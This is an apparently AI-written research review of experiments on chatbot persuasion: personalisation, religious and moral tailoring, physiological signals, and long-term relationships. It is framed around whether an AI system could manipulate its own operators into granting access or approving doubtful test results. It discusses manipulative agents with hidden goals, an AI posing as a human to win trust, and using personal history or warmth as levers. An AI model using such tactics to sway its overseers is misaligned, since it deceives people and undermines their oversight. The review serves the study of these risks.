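Simon's remark that personalisation "did not do very much" referred to a far larger study. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Three experiments tested how well 19 language models could persuade them on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after conversations that lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

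The researchers varied several things that might make a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra movement in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | +3.50 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, with open Llama models | +2.32 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, with commercial models | +0.63 |
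| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 |

The later training in the second row, called post-training, takes place after a model has learned from a large body of text and shapes how it behaves. The researchers also trained another model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This is close to Burtell and Woodside's comparison with a politician choosing between speechwriters' drafts.

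The figure for computing power is an average across all the models. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be much larger.

#### What the chatbots knew about people

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a conversation. The simplest was to give the chatbot the person's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it. The second was to train models on conversations that included this information and nine other details: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their view, and how important they thought the issue was. The third was to give all of these details to the model that selected the best reply.

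Together, these methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without personalisation. About 95% of a personalised conversation's effect would therefore have happened without the personal information. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

The researchers also found that each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Personalisation therefore increased persuasion by roughly as much as one or two extra claims. This comparison is approximate because the 0.30 figure is a correlation across different instructions to the chatbot.

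The small gain fits Coppock's view that people respond to the same information in much the same way, which is how Hackenburg and colleagues interpret it. But some of the personal information may have been redundant. If someone opposes a policy because of its cost, a chatbot can get this from their first reply. The experiment would then understate how useful it is to know someone's reasons, because the generic chatbot soon had them too.

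Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary personal details make a chatbot much more persuasive on average, and it is also evidence against the claim that these details add nothing.

#### Persuasion without accuracy

Greater persuasiveness sometimes came with a large loss of accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also estimated that combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and that 30% of claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

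The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. In one version, the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information. It made slightly more inaccurate claims than the same model told to provide information honestly, but was no more persuasive. So a system could mislead an operator while presenting a lot of evidence, even if the false parts contributed little to her decision.

#### Removing facts and removing personalisation

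*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, starting with a persuasive chatbot and removing one feature at a time. Its four experiments had about 6,500 participants in total and covered the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants talked to a chatbot for three to five rounds, and in the election experiments the chatbot argued for a particular candidate.

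The full version of the AI moved candidate preferences by about 10 points out of 100 in both Canada and Poland. Other people in each country talked to a version that did not use facts and evidence, or to one that did not personalise its arguments. Removing facts and evidence reduced the effect by more than half in Canada. In Poland it reduced the effect by about 78%, which would leave about two points. Removing personalisation made no significant difference in either country.

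A gain as small as the 0.43 points in the British study would have been very hard to detect with this sample size. The result is better evidence about the relative importance of personalisation and facts. If personalisation had mattered nearly as much as facts, removing it should have caused a similar drop.

A separate analysis of the conversations seems to contradict this. The researchers used language models to identify 27 persuasion strategies in the transcripts, then looked for the ones that best predicted a change of mind. Personalisation was among the strongest positive predictors, along with facts. But someone who talks openly gives a chatbot more to personalise and may also be more willing to reconsider, so the correlation could appear even if personalisation had no effect. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers randomly assigned participants to each version.

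### Adapting during the conversation

If a stored profile adds little because the chatbot can adapt as it goes, conversations should be more persuasive than written messages. The evidence on this is mixed. Lisa Argyle and colleagues compared the two in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on education with 1,819. In each, GPT-4 argued against the person's existing view in one of four ways:

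- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly
- a six-turn conversation based on motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change

The researchers expected each version to be more persuasive than the one before it. All four changed attitudes, but neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of two points or more, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

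Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that conversations were clearly more persuasive than single messages. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved it by 2.94 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.60 points more. Differences of this size should have been visible in Argyle's experiments.

The amount of information might explain the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues checked that their four versions made similar arguments. Hackenburg's conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so the chatbot could say far more than would fit in 200 words. If the conversations were more persuasive mainly because they contained more facts, their advantage would shrink when both formats made the same case. The two studies also used different models, issues and countries, so this explanation is a guess.

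Asking people about themselves didn't help either. Among other instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues tested one based on deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out someone's views before making an argument. The chatbots were significantly less persuasive with this instruction than when the researchers simply told them to be as persuasive as possible. They spent part of the conversation listening, which left less of it for evidence. The researchers also suggest that listening may work less well for an AI, because people may see it as less empathic than a human.

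#### Conspiracy theories and individual reasons

Adapting to someone may matter more when people hold the same belief for different reasons. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people had a three-turn conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* calls the resulting fall in belief relatively large, since other attempts to change such beliefs tend to be ineffective. It also notes that the experiment did not compare GPT-4 Turbo with human persuaders.

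Two people might both think that officials covered up an accident, one because of a photograph and the other because a witness changed his story. Explaining the photograph wouldn't answer the second person's doubts. Their ages and political parties wouldn't show which explanation each person needed, but each could tell a chatbot their reason in a sentence. Similarly, an operator might oppose giving an AI system more access because the last upgrade caused an outage. The system would learn this more easily by asking her than from her personnel file.

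This explanation is plausible, but the result doesn't establish it. The chatbot might have done well because it could draw on many facts about conspiracy theories, and might have persuaded people just as well without responding to their particular reasons. It also had some personal information in its instructions from the start, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite the experiment as an earlier example of personalising a conversation this way. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of that information from the benefit of adapting to replies.

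#### Separating a profile from adaptation

None of these experiments fully separates the effect of a profile from the effect of adapting during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measure how much a profile adds when the chatbot can already adapt. They also compare conversations with written messages, but this doesn't isolate the effect of adapting. Conversations also take longer and contain more information, and people have to put their own views into words, any of which could change someone's mind.

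Researchers could isolate the effect of adaptation by pairing each participant with someone who had already discussed the same issue with the chatbot from the same side. The participant would see the replies the chatbot had written for the earlier person. Both would receive the same facts in the same order, but only the earlier person would get answers to their own points. If researchers also gave the chatbot a profile of the earlier person in half the pairs, they could measure the effects of adaptation and of the profile separately, and see whether one made the other less useful.

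Some of the borrowed replies in this design would miss the point, which might annoy people and make the chatbot less persuasive. The experiment would then overstate the benefit of adaptation, much as comparing a well-matched message with a badly matched one can exaggerate the benefit of matching.

### Heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot could also adapt to signals that people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people talk to GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, in which the chatbot argued against an opinion they held. In two of them, the chatbot received the measurements after each turn. The participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

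Before people knew whether the chatbot had received their measurements, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had and 2.33 when it hadn't. Across all four conversations, people moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had their measurements. They moved towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

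An effect of 0.57 points would be equivalent to about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 20 times the gain from personal information in the British experiments. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07 points, or about 1 to 18 on the larger scale. Small experiments that find a significant effect often overestimate its size, because a smaller estimate wouldn't have reached significance.

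When the chatbot received the measurements, the researchers also told it to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. They removed this instruction when they withheld the measurements, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the data. A fairer comparison would have kept the instruction and given the chatbot meaningless measurements or somebody else's.

An earlier test by Wei and colleagues partly addresses this problem. Four researchers compared replies the chatbot wrote with and without the measurements and the instruction. They saw signs that it was adapting to emotion in 99.6% of judgements when it had both, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and 2.8% when it had only the measurements. The measurements therefore affected what the chatbot wrote. But the test didn't measure persuasion, and nobody checked whether the chatbot had inferred people's emotions correctly.

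The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it didn't have them. Its replies were limited to two sentences, so asking fewer questions left more room for argument. This might have made it more persuasive even if the measurements contained nothing useful about the person.

The experiment is still worth repeating on a larger scale, because it tests information that an ordinary profile doesn't contain. The age and politics recorded in a profile stay the same throughout a conversation, whereas a faster heartbeat might show that a particular sentence had affected someone. Few operators wear a headset at work, but many wear a watch that records their pulse. An employer could withhold those readings from an AI system.

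### How much a profile could add

The results of the debates with GPT-4 and the British conversations can be put on roughly the same scale, although they seem very different. Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π gives an approximate standardised difference. The 49% increase in odds in the debates becomes about 0.22 standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100, that is a gain of 5.5 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.4 to 11.

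The British estimate of 0.43 points falls near the bottom of this range, so the two experiments are compatible. The British estimate is more precise and deserves much more weight. For the average person discussing a political issue, the gain from ordinary personal details is probably around half a point, though it could have been several points in the debates.

A profile may still have made a few people much easier to persuade without this showing in the averages. Researchers could look for such people by checking whether changes of opinion vary more widely when the chatbot has a profile. That would be more informative for someone worried about operators than another estimate of the average gain.

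The profiles were also quite shallow. Neither the six facts in the debates nor the nine extra details in the British experiments included religion. Some people may have mentioned their faith when explaining a political view, but the researchers didn't vary whether the chatbot had this information. They also didn't compare chatbots with and without information about a bereavement, a divorce or a past failure at work. Salvi and colleagues think that using personality traits or moral values would probably have stronger effects than their basic profiles did, but they didn't test this.

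A past event could be more useful to a persuader than a demographic fact because it can bear directly on a decision. Suppose an operator once lost a promotion because she shut down a system over a false alarm. That experience might affect how she judges the next alarm far more than her age or political party does. It might also make her harder to influence, because she has thought about such decisions more carefully than her colleagues. Researchers could study this with volunteers who agree to share a past experience at work and then make a simulated decision related to it. They would need to give the personalised chatbot and the generic one the same information about the decision, so that the two differed only in what they knew about the volunteer's past.

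## Whether religion and moral identity are stronger levers

Most of the profiles in these experiments recorded facts such as age, occupation and political party. Faith and moral values might be more useful to a persuader, because they are often central to how people see themselves and can directly influence what they think they should do.

The main studies of AI persuasion don't settle whether religion and moral identity are stronger levers, because none of them compared an AI conversation tailored to one person's religious beliefs with an equally good conversation that ignored them. The experiments with written messages used at most a person's religious affiliation or religiosity score. The closest evidence comes from religious messages written by humans and from AI conversations matched to moral values.

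### Why faith might help or hinder a persuader

*The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes* (Sarkar and Coppock, 2026) brings together several reasons political scientists have for expecting religious messages to be unusually persuasive. Believers may give extra weight to ideas from their own tradition because religion is a large part of who they are. A familiar phrase can remind them of a long argument they already accept, so the speaker doesn't have to make it. They may also defer to a trusted source such as a local pastor. And religious claims can promise rewards or threaten punishments that worldly evidence can't disprove.

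An AI system could easily use a religious tradition's language, since its training text probably includes more of the tradition's writings than most members have read, but it would be harder for the system to gain a pastor's authority.

Faith can also make someone harder to influence. An operator who has studied her religion for thirty years has settled views about what it requires, and may notice when someone misuses it. The system would also have to connect her faith to a decision about access to payment records, a subject few religions address.

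She may also have a community to consult. Church members can pass on their trust in a swindler, as they do in affinity fraud, but they could also warn an operator that a chatbot's religious advice sounds wrong. This protects her only if she tells them about the advice, and she might not be free to discuss a confidential system with her pastor.

Believers may also dislike software that imitates a religious role. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, recounts that an AI "priest" on Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of launch, after a public backlash. It also mentions warnings from the Vatican against putting artefacts in God's place and from Pope Leo XIV against relying on AI as an oracle. But millions of people use chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even deities, so this dislike is far from universal.

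Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which J. C. Jackson and colleagues found that exposure to robot preachers undermined religious commitment. If chatbots have the same effect, a system that adopted a religious role might weaken the commitment its manipulation relied on. But a robot giving a sermon is quite different from a private chat about work. A person could also become less committed to her religion without trusting the machine any less.

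### Religious messages in political experiments

Sarkar and Coppock tested whether religious messages persuade people by reanalysing the original data from earlier experiments, using the same method for all of them. They produced 58 estimates from 43 studies in 26 papers by other researchers. The experiments took place in countries including the United States, India, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria, and covered subjects such as immigration, climate change and women's political leadership. Almost all of the messages were Christian or Muslim.

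The effects below are in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The spread is the researchers' estimate of the standard deviation of the true effects across settings.

| Comparison | Number of estimates | Average effect | Standard error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message against no message or an unrelated one | 36 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Religious message against a similar secular message | 14 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
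| Religious leader's endorsement against no religious endorsement | 8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | About 3 |

None of the three averages differs significantly from zero. The comparison with a secular message comes closest to measuring the gain from tailoring, because both messages make a similar case and only one uses religious terms. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to 2.9 points. This is good evidence against a large average benefit from religious wording, but a benefit of one or two points is still possible. That would be several times the 0.43 points that personal details added in the British conversations.

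Effects differed widely between settings, which the averages don't show. A message against sectarianism in India moved people by 11 points compared with no message, and a message in Nigeria about accepting former combatants back into the community moved them by 10. Across the 36 estimates in that comparison, effects ranged from −14 to +31 points. That range exaggerates the real differences, because small experiments often produce extreme results by chance.

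Sarkar and Coppock assume that the real effects follow a normal distribution. With an average of 0.9 points and a standard deviation of 2.4, religious wording would do worse than secular wording in about 35% of settings and better by more than 5 points in about 4%. These percentages are rough because the average and the spread are both uncertain, but they suggest that a persuader who couldn't tell which setting it was in would gain very little by choosing the religious version.

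#### Whether believers moved more

The average effect could be small because the messages worked only on believers. Sarkar and Coppock checked for this by comparing members of the relevant religion with other people, and more religious members with less religious ones. They measured how religious people were by attendance at services or by how important people said religion was to them.

Religious people were not clearly influenced more than others. Two of the 22 comparisons between members and non-members were statistically significant, but neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. One of the 44 comparisons between more and less religious members was significant, and it remained so after the correction.

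The appendix to Sarkar and Coppock's paper gives the average differences. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, religious messages moved members 1.2 points more than non-members (standard error 2.1), and moved the more religious members 1.5 points more than the less religious (standard error 1.3). Compared with a secular message, both differences were about zero. Endorsements by religious leaders moved the more religious people 2.9 points less (standard error 1.3). That is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but it is one of six such averages and could be due to chance.

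One American experiment tested whether an endorsement from a prominent evangelical leader made people think that wearing masks against Covid-19 was more important. The endorsement moved evangelicals who went to church regularly by 2.0 points and those who didn't by 5.3 points, though the gap is well within the margin of error.

These results fit Coppock's earlier argument that the same information moves different people by about the same amount. They weaken the idea that religion is a special lever but don't rule it out. Given the standard errors, more religious members could respond as much as 4 points more to a religious message than less religious members. The measures are also crude. A person who attends every week out of habit counts as highly religious, and two members of one denomination may disagree about a great deal. The experimenters aimed their messages at whole religions or denominations,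 so none tested an argument built around one person's beliefs.

#### Reminders of religion

Religion might also influence someone without an argument. Some experiments use religious primes, or reminders of religion, such as a puzzle containing religious words. Sarkar and Coppock left these out because primes don't argue for a view. *Does Religious Priming Induce Greater Prejudice?* (Snell, 2022) cites an earlier meta-analysis that linked religious primes to more helpful and generous behaviour. This may be because primes remind believers that a god is watching and will reward good deeds and punish bad ones.

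A religious reminder might not help an AI system trying to get an operator to approve a doubtful test result. If she felt that God was watching her, she might check the result more carefully.

### Conversations matched to moral values

Moral values are easier to test than religious beliefs, because researchers can score everyone on the same questionnaire. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could increase support for transgender rights by appealing to each person's values. For the study, 2,877 Americans completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in November 2024, which measures how much importance people place on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

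Half the participants then discussed transgender rights with GPT-4o for about six exchanges. The researchers instructed it to argue for those rights by appealing to the person's own values. The control group went straight to the final questions.

People who talked to GPT-4o rated their feelings towards transgender people 3.9 to 5.2 points warmer than the control group did on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on the statistical method. They also said they were more willing to take actions such as signing a petition. A week later, the estimated difference in warmth had fallen to 1.6 to 3.8 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

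By then, more than half the participants had dropped out. One of the most careful estimates for the second week has a 95% confidence interval of −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the effect could have disappeared or mostly lasted.

Dropout may also have inflated the first result. In the first session, 12.2% of the conversation group left before the end, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the people who left were the most hostile to transgender rights, the conversation would look more persuasive than it was. Under the worst assumptions about who left, the effect on warmth could have been as low as −2 points, but the effect on willingness to act would still be positive.

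The larger problem for measuring the effect of tailoring is that nobody in the experiment had a generic conversation. The experiment only compares a tailored conversation with no conversation. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of matching people's values from the effect of the conversation itself.

#### How closely GPT-4o matched people

The researchers tried to get around this by studying the transcripts. They had another language model label the values that GPT-4o emphasised, then compared these with each person's questionnaire. GPT-4o gave fairness the most weight in about nine conversations out of ten. It adjusted its emphasis to people's answers, but often only slightly. For example, going from the lowest possible loyalty score to the highest raised loyalty's share of the emphasis by only about 6 percentage points.

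GPT-4o used both of the person's top two values in 36% of conversations, one of them in 48% and neither in 16%. After statistical adjustments, people ended up 4.8 points warmer when it used both values than when it used neither, with a standard error of 1.9.

This would be a large effect if the matching caused it. If a full match counts as 1 and a half match as 0.5, the average conversation scored 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.60. Matching would then account for 0.60 × 4.8 = 2.9 points of an average effect of roughly 4, or more than two-thirds. In the British conversations, personal information accounted for only about 5% of the effect.

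Moral values may be that much more useful than demographic facts, but GPT-4o often argued from fairness, which suggests another explanation. People who already cared most about fairness would often get arguments that matched their values even if GPT-4o ignored their scores, and they may be easier to persuade about equal rights. The researchers adjusted for people's fairness and care scores, politics and initial feelings, which reduces but doesn't remove this problem. Receptive people may also have steered the conversation towards values they shared with the chatbot. A week later, matching had no detectable additional effect.

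A fairer test would compare these conversations with others in which GPT-4o had no moral scores, or had another participant's.

Some of the transcripts suggest that moral tailoring can lead to religious language. In one example conversation with someone who prioritised purity, GPT-4o brought up the teachings of religious leaders, although the researchers had set it up to match moral values, not religion. In another, it counted itself among people who believe in compassion and fairness, which could mislead anyone who took it literally.

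### Whether religious people trust AI more

A system wouldn't need religious arguments if religious people were already more willing to take its advice. Zheng and colleagues examined a related question in 2025, asking 695 Americans across two surveys how often they prayed or attended services and how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot.

People who were more religious consulted AI more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious behaviour accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people consulted it. The relationship remained after adjustments for age, education, income, social status and politics.

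Most of the link between religious behaviour and seeking advice from AI seems to reflect a general habit of asking for advice. Zheng and colleagues also recorded how often people sought moral advice from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. In the first survey, each additional point on the scale of religious behaviour was associated with 0.32 points more AI advice-seeking, but only 0.06 points more when comparing people who consulted those 13 sources equally often. In the second survey, the same comparison reduced the figure from 0.36 to 0.12. Religious people therefore seem to use chatbots alongside other advisers, which is fairly reassuring because someone who asks several people is more likely to hear an objection to what the chatbot told her.

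The evidence that religious people see AI as a moral authority is weaker. They were more likely to say so in both surveys, but in the second the relationship was no longer significant after adjusting for demographics and politics. They also tended to see chatbots as slightly more humanlike, which recalls Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was a person. But this did not independently explain why they asked AI for advice more often.

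Zheng and colleagues suggest that religiosity may make believers receptive to AI, but acknowledge that a survey at one point in time can't establish a cause. The answers might also partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires, because the questions about prayer, services and AI advice all used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". Anyone who tends to choose high numbers would appear both more religious and keener on AI.

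The surveys also measured only whether people asked for advice, not whether they followed it. An operator's situation differs from theirs because she may receive a recommendation about a fault without asking for one, and she may have professional reasons to doubt it that are unrelated to her faith.

### Advice about changing religion

An AI system can respond differently to people of different faiths without having a goal or a stored profile. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models with questions from an imaginary user who had belonged to one religion all their life and felt drawn to another. The study used 14 categories, including atheism and agnosticism, and covered every change between them in both directions. This produced 182 questions (14 × 13) for each model and 3,640 answers in total.

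GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1, for strongly discouraging the change, to 7, for strongly encouraging it. Six people also scored a sample of 28 answers, and their ratings agreed closely with GPT-5.4's. The researchers then calculated how unevenly each model treated joining and leaving:

asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |J − L|

R is the number of religions, J is the average score when the user wants to join a religion, and L is the average score when the user wants to leave it. If a model scores 5 for joining a religion and 3 for leaving it, that religion contributes 2 to the sum. A model that scores the same for joining each religion as for leaving it has an asymmetry of 0.

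Every model treated religions unevenly. Chance alone would push the measure of unevenness above zero, because absolute differences can't cancel out, but the patterns also recurred in repeated runs and with different wordings. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of faith, while the others tended to encourage them. The models also differed in which religions they favoured. For nine of the 14 categories, no more than 75% of the models leaned the same way.

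Israelsen and colleagues don't treat every difference as bias. Some religions don't accept new members, for example, and a sensible adviser might mention that. The researchers found no model actively advocating a change of religion, and they didn't measure whether the answers influenced anyone.

The uneven answers make manipulation at work harder to detect. A system that writes to operators of two faiths in noticeably different ways may be trying to influence them, or it may treat those faiths differently even when it has nothing to gain.

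## Whether short experiments say anything about long working relationships

Most participants in these experiments talked to an AI system once, for a few minutes, about a question they had no power to decide. An operator may work with the same system for months and make decisions that take effect. The experiments differ from her situation in four main ways:

- They last minutes, whereas a working relationship lasts months.
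- They recruit paid strangers, whereas operators are trained staff.
- They mostly record opinions, whereas an operator's decisions have consequences.
- They report averages, whereas an organisation's safety may depend on its most susceptible person.

Some of these differences probably make the experiments understate the danger to operators, and others probably make them overstate it. The differences can also affect a system's total influence and the extra influence it gains from tailoring differently.

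### Minutes and months

Short conversations probably understate how far a system could influence someone over time. If it fails to persuade an operator on Monday, it can try again on Thursday, and by then she may have seen it get a dozen other things right and trust it more.

It is harder to judge whether short experiments overstate or understate the gain from tailoring. Over several months, a system could learn about a bereavement or a failed project, which none of the experimental profiles contained. But a system that started without a profile would learn the same things by working with the same person. So short experiments may understate the value of personal knowledge in general while overstating the value of having it before the first conversation.

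*Talk2AI* (2026) notes that research on AI persuasion often measures only the immediate effect of a single exposure. In its study, each participant discussed one topic, such as climate change or maths anxiety, with the same AI model over four weeks. Other researchers can use the resulting dataset to study how influence develops.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) also followed people for four weeks. The AI corrected their mistaken beliefs during conversations, and its effect may have grown over time. But people became worse at judging new items without its help. Their accuracy after using the AI fell by 7.7 percentage points per step, while their baseline accuracy fell by 3.5 points. The researchers suspect short-term dependency or mental fatigue. If dependency is the reason, an operator might get worse at checking a system the more she relied on it. Fatigue would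 be less worrying, because she could take a break.

### How quickly the effects fade

Part of the persuasive effect of a single conversation can last at least a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' American election experiment remained a month later. In their British study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

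Hackenburg and colleagues used a longer follow-up in their comparison of AI systems with debaters and other skilled persuaders. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

These results suggest that influence fades quickly at first and then more slowly. About 15% of the AI's effect remained after ten months. If 60% of the effect had disappeared every month, only about a ten-thousandth would have remained (0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001). The comparison is rough because the follow-ups come from different experiments with different models.

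*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a small study, found no sign that a chatbot's influence faded over two weeks. About 50 people talked to a chatbot that tried to change their moral judgements and to a neutral one. On an index of proportional change, the difference between the two chatbots' effects was 0.107 immediately afterwards and 0.128 two weeks later. The later result was only just significant (P = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers, so some fading is still possible.

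The fading of persuasive effects protects an operator less than it protects a voter, because a voter has to stay persuaded until election day, while an operator might approve a request during the conversation itself. The follow-ups also measured the effect of whole conversations, so they don't show whether any extra persuasion from tailoring would last.

### A week of messages

The experiment that most resembles a developing relationship comes from research on fraud. In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks or months gaining a victim's affection or friendship by text, then steer them towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could build this kind of trust in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*.

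The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that pretended to be human. Both kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic and followed similar plans based on real scams. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

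On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also trusted the AI agent more, as measured by a combined score from three questionnaires (P = 0.007).

The difference in compliance is less certain than the difference in trust. An exact test comparing ten and four installations among 22 people gives a P-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people installed both apps. The apps also differed, since the AI agent recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the human partners were university staff, not experienced fraudsters.

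The volunteers believed that the AI agent was a person, whereas an operator knows that she is using software, so the result probably overstates what a system could do at work. Requiring 15 minutes a day weakens the experiment as a study of scams, because real victims can stop replying, but makes it more like a job.

The agent worked from summaries of earlier days, so it could refer back to what someone had told it. The experiment can't show how much this simple form of personal knowledge helped, because nobody talked to an agent without it. Perfect recall doesn't seem to have been necessary. The agent sometimes made mistakes such as forgetting a volunteer's name, and people readily accepted an apology for being forgetful. Volunteers described it as attentive, and one called it "a very good listener".

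### Memory and warmth

A long relationship could also make people give more weight to what an AI system tells them. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a preprint on how AI systems affect what people believe, treats a system's output as testimony about the world and proposes that the system's settings, such as its memory and its manner towards the user, affect how reliable that testimony seems.

A simple version of this idea treats a person's new view as a weighted average:

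new view = (a × own view + b × system's view) / (a + b)

Here a and b are the weights an operator gives to her own view and to the system's. Suppose she rates the safety of a software change at 40 out of 100, and the system tells her it should be 80. If she gives her own view four times as much weight as the system's, her rating rises to (4 × 40 + 80) / 5 = 48. If months of friendly conversation lead her to weight the two equally, the same argument from the system raises her rating to 60.

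If this is right, memory could increase a system's influence without making its arguments any better suited to the listener. An experiment that adds a profile to a nine-minute conversation would mostly miss this effect. An employer's choice of settings would also matter, because a system that is warm and remembers everything could influence its operators without planning to.

But this is a hypothesis based on case reports rather than measurement. Clinicians have described delusions that seem closely associated with long conversations with AI, and many more users have reported milder changes, including "revelatory" experiences. These cases don't establish that the conversations caused the beliefs, since someone who is becoming unwell may also talk to a chatbot more. They also can't show how much memory or warmth contributed.

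### Paid strangers and trained staff

Experiments with strangers probably overstate how easily an AI system could sway an expert about her own subject, because strangers have more to learn and lose nothing by agreeing. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jillian Fisher, who studies AI and society at the University of Washington, said her research suggests that people who know more about how AI models work are less susceptible to them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that distrust can also weaken an AI's influence. An operator who has seen a system make mistakes might be wary of it too.

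However, participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. An operator who asks for a summary of the error logs doesn't expect the reply to try to persuade them. Jacob Teeny, a persuasion psychologist, told Science News that chatbots' persuasion outside experiments is often implicit and harder to spot. Experience can also make an operator less careful, because checking a system's next answer may seem unnecessary once it has been right 200 times.

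Operators on one team also tend to be more alike than members of the public. If they are all engineers with similar training, one message written for engineers may suit nearly all of them. Experiments on the public might therefore overstate how much it helps to know an operator's education or job.

### Opinions and consequential acts

Measuring opinions probably overstates the effect on decisions, because someone can move several points towards a view without acting on it. In the American election experiment, chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News. But some of an operator's decisions take far less persuasion than changing sides in an election. A small push may be enough to sway her if she is undecided about a doubtful test result.

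AI also seems to influence behaviour, not just opinions, about as well as people do. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on attitudes or actual behaviour, although AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do. The meta-analysis compares AI with humans, so it doesn't show how often a changed opinion leads to action.

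In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices rather than opinions. They gave 233 people three hypothetical problems each, either financial (such as which fitness tracker to buy) or emotional (such as how to respond to criticism at work). Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

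The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and a third agent had a hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option. Two cells contain two figures because the paper's abstract and results section report different numbers.

| Agent | Financial problems | Emotional problems |
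|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% or 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% or 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

With either set of figures, the hidden goal increased harmful switches by more than 25 percentage points. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched. All three agents knew the participant's personality traits, so the experiment shows that the system's goal mattered a great deal but doesn't measure how much tailoring helped.

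The size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to real decisions. Participants chose for an imaginary person and had no money at stake. The products were also invented, so participants couldn't look up reviews or draw on past experience. An operator has far more reason to check what a system tells her.

However, the researchers excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them from distress. This may have removed some of the people the agents would have influenced most.

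### Averages and the most susceptible person

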